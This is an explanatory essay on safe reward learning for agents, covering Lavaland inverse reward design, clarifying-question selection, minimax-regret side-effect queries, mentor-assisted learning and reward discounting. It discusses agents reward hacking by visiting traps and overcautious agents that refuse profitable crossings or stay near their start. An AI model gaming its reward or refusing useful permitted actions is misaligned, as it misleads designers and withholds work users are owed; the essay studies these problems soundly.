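In the two easier conditions, the robot's features labelled the terrain directly. One condition included a feature for lava, but the training maps gave the designer no reason to choose its weight carefully. In the other, two sensors gave the same reading for every terrain in training, but in the test one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The literal robot could therefore head for lava. The cautious robot took into account that the designer could equally well have rewarded either sensor's reading, so it preferred squares that both sensors identified as the target.

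The two harder conditions had no feature for lava. Each square produced 50 numbers, whose average and spread depended on the terrain. The designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to sort squares into those three types and based the reward on its output.

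The cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one. With raw numbers, this was true even though nobody had defined lava. Lava's readings differed from those of the other terrains, and rewards that would penalise such readings fitted the training maps as well as the written reward did. All the methods did worse with the classifier, which had only three labels, none of them for lava, and sometimes labelled lava as the target. If each of ten lava squares had a 5% chance of this, at least one would be mislabelled as the target on about 40% of maps.

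This is good evidence that the inference can work without a list of hazards, but lava was the only new terrain in the test. A robot that refused to enter anything unfamiliar would also have avoided it. Testing a new but harmless terrain would have shown how much the caution reduces performance. The researchers also chose their planning method by comparing several on the two easier conditions, and a designer who hadn't thought of lava couldn't make that comparison.

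A risk distribution makes this kind of inference harder because it gives every state a value, including states the designers never considered. In Shahrooei and Baheri's grid, an open square of lava would get the same safety value as any other open square. The agent couldn't tell that this value wasn't a judgement about lava unless it knew which squares the designers had in mind.

### Choosing what to ask

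If the agent can ask a well-informed person about the terrain, it crosses only when the answer is "harmless". This policy is worth 3(1 − p), as the last column of the table shows. For the expected-value agent, asking adds the most at p = 0.3, where it adds 2.1. At p = 0.01 it adds only 0.07, so the agent should cross without asking if the person's time and annoyance amount to 0.1. For the worst-case agent, asking at p = 0.01 adds 2.97, because that agent would otherwise never cross.

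*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this reasoning to assistants that talk with a user. It subtracts a penalty for communication from the value of reaching the user's goal. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps someone build a structure in Minecraft without being told which structure. The assistant and the person share a reward that only the person knows, so the assistant benefits from learning about it. The paper argues that training on ratings of single replies instead discourages a model from asking clarifying questions.

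When there are many possible questions, an agent can choose the one with the largest expected information gain, or expected reduction in the entropy of its beliefs, as Liampas does. But entropy doesn't measure the stakes. If the agent is equally unsure about both, learning whether a terrain's penalty is 10 or 0 counts as much as learning whether the penalty for grass is 0.1 or 0.2.

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that chooses questions by their effect on what it can do. The agent sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know about. It treats the unknown features as forbidden to change until the user says otherwise. It can ask one question about up to k features, and it picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most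 the agent could lose by asking that question instead of the best one.

Suppose a robot has a safe route worth 0 and may ask about two things. A route worth 10 needs permission to dirty a carpet and move a box. A route worth 9 needs permission to open a door, and a route worth 8 needs permission only to dirty the carpet.

| Robot asks about | Worst case | Value after this question | Value after the best question | Regret |
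|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and box | User allows only the door | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Carpet and door | User allows only the carpet and box | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Box and door | User allows only the carpet and box | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The robot should ask about the carpet and the door, even though the best route needs the carpet and the box. A greedy robot would ask about what the best route needs and could end up with nothing.

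The number of possible questions grows quickly, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh first discard features that no optimal plan would change. In their main example, this leaves two boxes, a door and the carpet, and their algorithm can skip 11 of the 16 combinations. They ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets that the user might or might not want kept clean. Compared with a greedy method, theirs did best when it could ask about four features and all ten were relevant. When it could ask about nearly everything, even random questions worked well.

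A badly chosen question can't make this agent unsafe, because the agent changes only what the user has allowed. The agent may only miss a chance to find a faster route. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, covers robots that start without a safe route. The robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe route or proves that none exists.

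### What the person has to know

Zhang, Durfee and Singh assume that the robot knows what its actions will do and is unsure only about what the user minds. "May I move this box?" is a reasonable question because the user knows what is in the box. But if the robot asks whether the floor is too slippery, the user may know no more than the robot does, and a confident wrong answer removes the caution that would have protected the robot.

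The questions in Liampas's method are much harder. The agent presents several candidate reward functions, and the person chooses the one that leads to the best behaviour on each map in a batch. The agent therefore learns how the same rewards perform in different places. On 12 × 12 grids, an earlier method that used a single map came close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions but never learned the reward exactly. With batches of ten maps, Liampas's agent learned it exactly from one question, which took ten answers. When new features appeared with each batch, it needed about 40 answers.

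A program that knew the true reward supplied all these answers. People don't have a true reward written down, and Liampas points out that they would find it very difficult to judge a reward function from its weights. Showing them the routes each candidate produces on particular maps would probably help, but they might still miss a danger that none of those maps contain.

The agent could ask for a demonstration instead. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies agents that have to learn where some mistakes are permanent. In one example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience shows which is which, so no method can guarantee a good result without help or further assumptions.

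In their algorithm, the agent picks a likely action and checks whether a mentor has taken that action in a similar state. If not, it asks the mentor what to do. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that its rate of asking falls to zero, even with infinitely many states and no chance to start again.

The rate of questions can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each state, Plaut and colleagues' upper limit on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the limit for a million steps is about 3% of steps when n = 1 and 53% when n = 10. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent recorded data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

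### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, from April 2026, gives the agent another way to act on its doubts. The agent keeps five separate estimates of each action's value and also looks at how much human raters disagree about the reward. With the paper's settings, an action's score is

μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h),

where μ is the average estimated value, σ_m is the standard deviation of the five estimates and σ_h is that of the ratings. An action worth 10 with a total disagreement of 3 scores 2.5, so the agent prefers an action that is reliably worth 4.

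This reverses when values are negative. An action worth −10 with a disagreement of 3 scores −2.5, which is higher than the score of an action worth −4 with no disagreement. The paper proves that disagreement lowers the score only when the value is positive. If the reward includes a large penalty for harm, the formula can therefore rank a severe but uncertain harm above a minor, certain one.

The main test was a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 4 for each visit to any of three traps, which the designer wanted the agent to avoid. In the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times, 93.6% fewer. But the discounting agent's average reward was only 1.23. Each step subtracted 0.1 and an episode lasted at most 80 steps, so any episode that reached the goal would have had a total reward of at least 2. The agent must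 have missed the goal in some episodes, and probably in most.

The raters were simulated, and one was programmed to be five times as erratic about traps as about other squares, which in effect told the agent where the traps were. On a smaller grid, an agent that used only the disagreement between its own estimates had 4 trap visits, compared with 16 for a standard agent and none for the full method. The agent's own uncertainty therefore accounted for much of the reduction there, but the result with raters is weak evidence about real people, who might all find a trap attractive.

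The method assumes rewards are wrong mainly where the estimates or raters disagree. It also assumes any safety constraints are correct, so it is meant to complement a risk assignment and can't check whether one is right. If the estimates or raters all score an unmarked shaft as ordinary floor, the agent has no reason to discount the reward for crossing it.

### Somebody still has to write the prior

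In the short-cut example, the robot's belief about unknown terrain came entirely from its prior. A designer who never thought of lava still has to give the robot a prior in which unfamiliar terrain might be very bad. If the prior sets p to 0.01 instead of 0.5, an expected-value agent crosses, and it may not find it worthwhile to ask first. The designer has replaced a judgement about each danger with a judgement about dangers in general, which can also be wrong.

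Newer work has the same dependence. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot infers which shape a person wants to build out of blocks. The set of possible goals, their initial probabilities, and a model of how the person acts are all inputs. The robot needs the model to interpret the person's actions. β has a similar role in inverse reward design. If it is too high, the robot trusts a careless designer too much.

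One reply is that even a vague prior over objectives can be useful. The engineer only has to allow that a new kind of terrain might matter a lot, without thinking of lava in particular. An agent that plans for the worst case doesn't need accurate probabilities, as long as the harmful possibility appears in its sample.

Answers can also correct a poor prior. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% belief that the terrain is harmful, and people who are right 95% of the time tell it that it is. One such answer raises the belief to 16%, and a second, independent one raises it to 78%. But answers can't change a prior of zero, and the robot only gets them if it asks.

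Plaut and colleagues' agent needs a measure of distance between states rather than a prior over objectives. They assume that what the mentor does in one state works nearly as well in states close to it. If a wet step and a dry step are close by this measure, the agent will treat the mentor's behaviour on the dry one as good advice for the wet one. The designer therefore has to choose a distance that reflects danger, which is the same difficulty as choosing the ground cost in optimal transport. The designer still has to decide what is dangerous, but people may find a distance easier to specify than a prior.

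### When no feature reveals the danger

The robot can be uncertain only about distinctions it can represent. If it can't tell a wet step from a dry one, training on dry steps will make it confident about both, and it can't ask about the difference.

The form of the reward can cause the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their method would work poorly if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values. Suppose lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow. Yellow light is red plus green, so any weighted sum of these values that penalises both lava and grass must also penalise the target. The robot can't learn the true reward from any amount of evidence, because that reward isn't among the possibilities it considers.

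Designers can reduce this risk by letting the robot reason about raw sensor readings instead of a few chosen categories, as in the harder Lavaland conditions. This works if the danger affects the readings at all. Using raw readings also makes more situations look new, so the robot takes more detours and asks more questions.

### Too cautious to be useful

The worst-case agent in the table refuses to cross because of a one-in-a-hundred risk of losing 10, although crossing would gain 2.9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that such an agent would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. In Liampas's experiments, cautious robots sometimes stayed near their starting square because everywhere else was uncertain. As with false alarms, the designer may respond by making the agent less cautious.

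A less extreme rule is to choose actions, as well as questions, by minimising the maximum regret. If the short cut gained 6 instead of 3, crossing would be worth 6 or −4. The agent could miss out on 6 by going round but lose only 4 by crossing, so it would cross under this rule but still not under the worst-case rule. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that policies chosen this way came much closer to the best achievable reward than worst-case policies did. But this rule ignores probabilities too. The agent would cross even if the terrain were harmful nine times out of ten, when crossing loses 3 on average. The rule is better suited to mistakes that the agent can make up for later than to ones it can't, such as falling down a shaft.

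Asking works better when somebody can answer, because the agent can be cautious and still use the short cut when it is safe. Marklund and colleagues give another reason to let the agent ask as it goes. In their model, a designer who fixes the objective in advance doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the instructions must cover perhaps millions or billions of them. An agent that first learns about its surroundings could ask only about the outcomes it can reach. The researchers suggest updating the objective continually in this way, but leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The agent would still have to ask before it acted, and the person would have to understand what it proposed to do.
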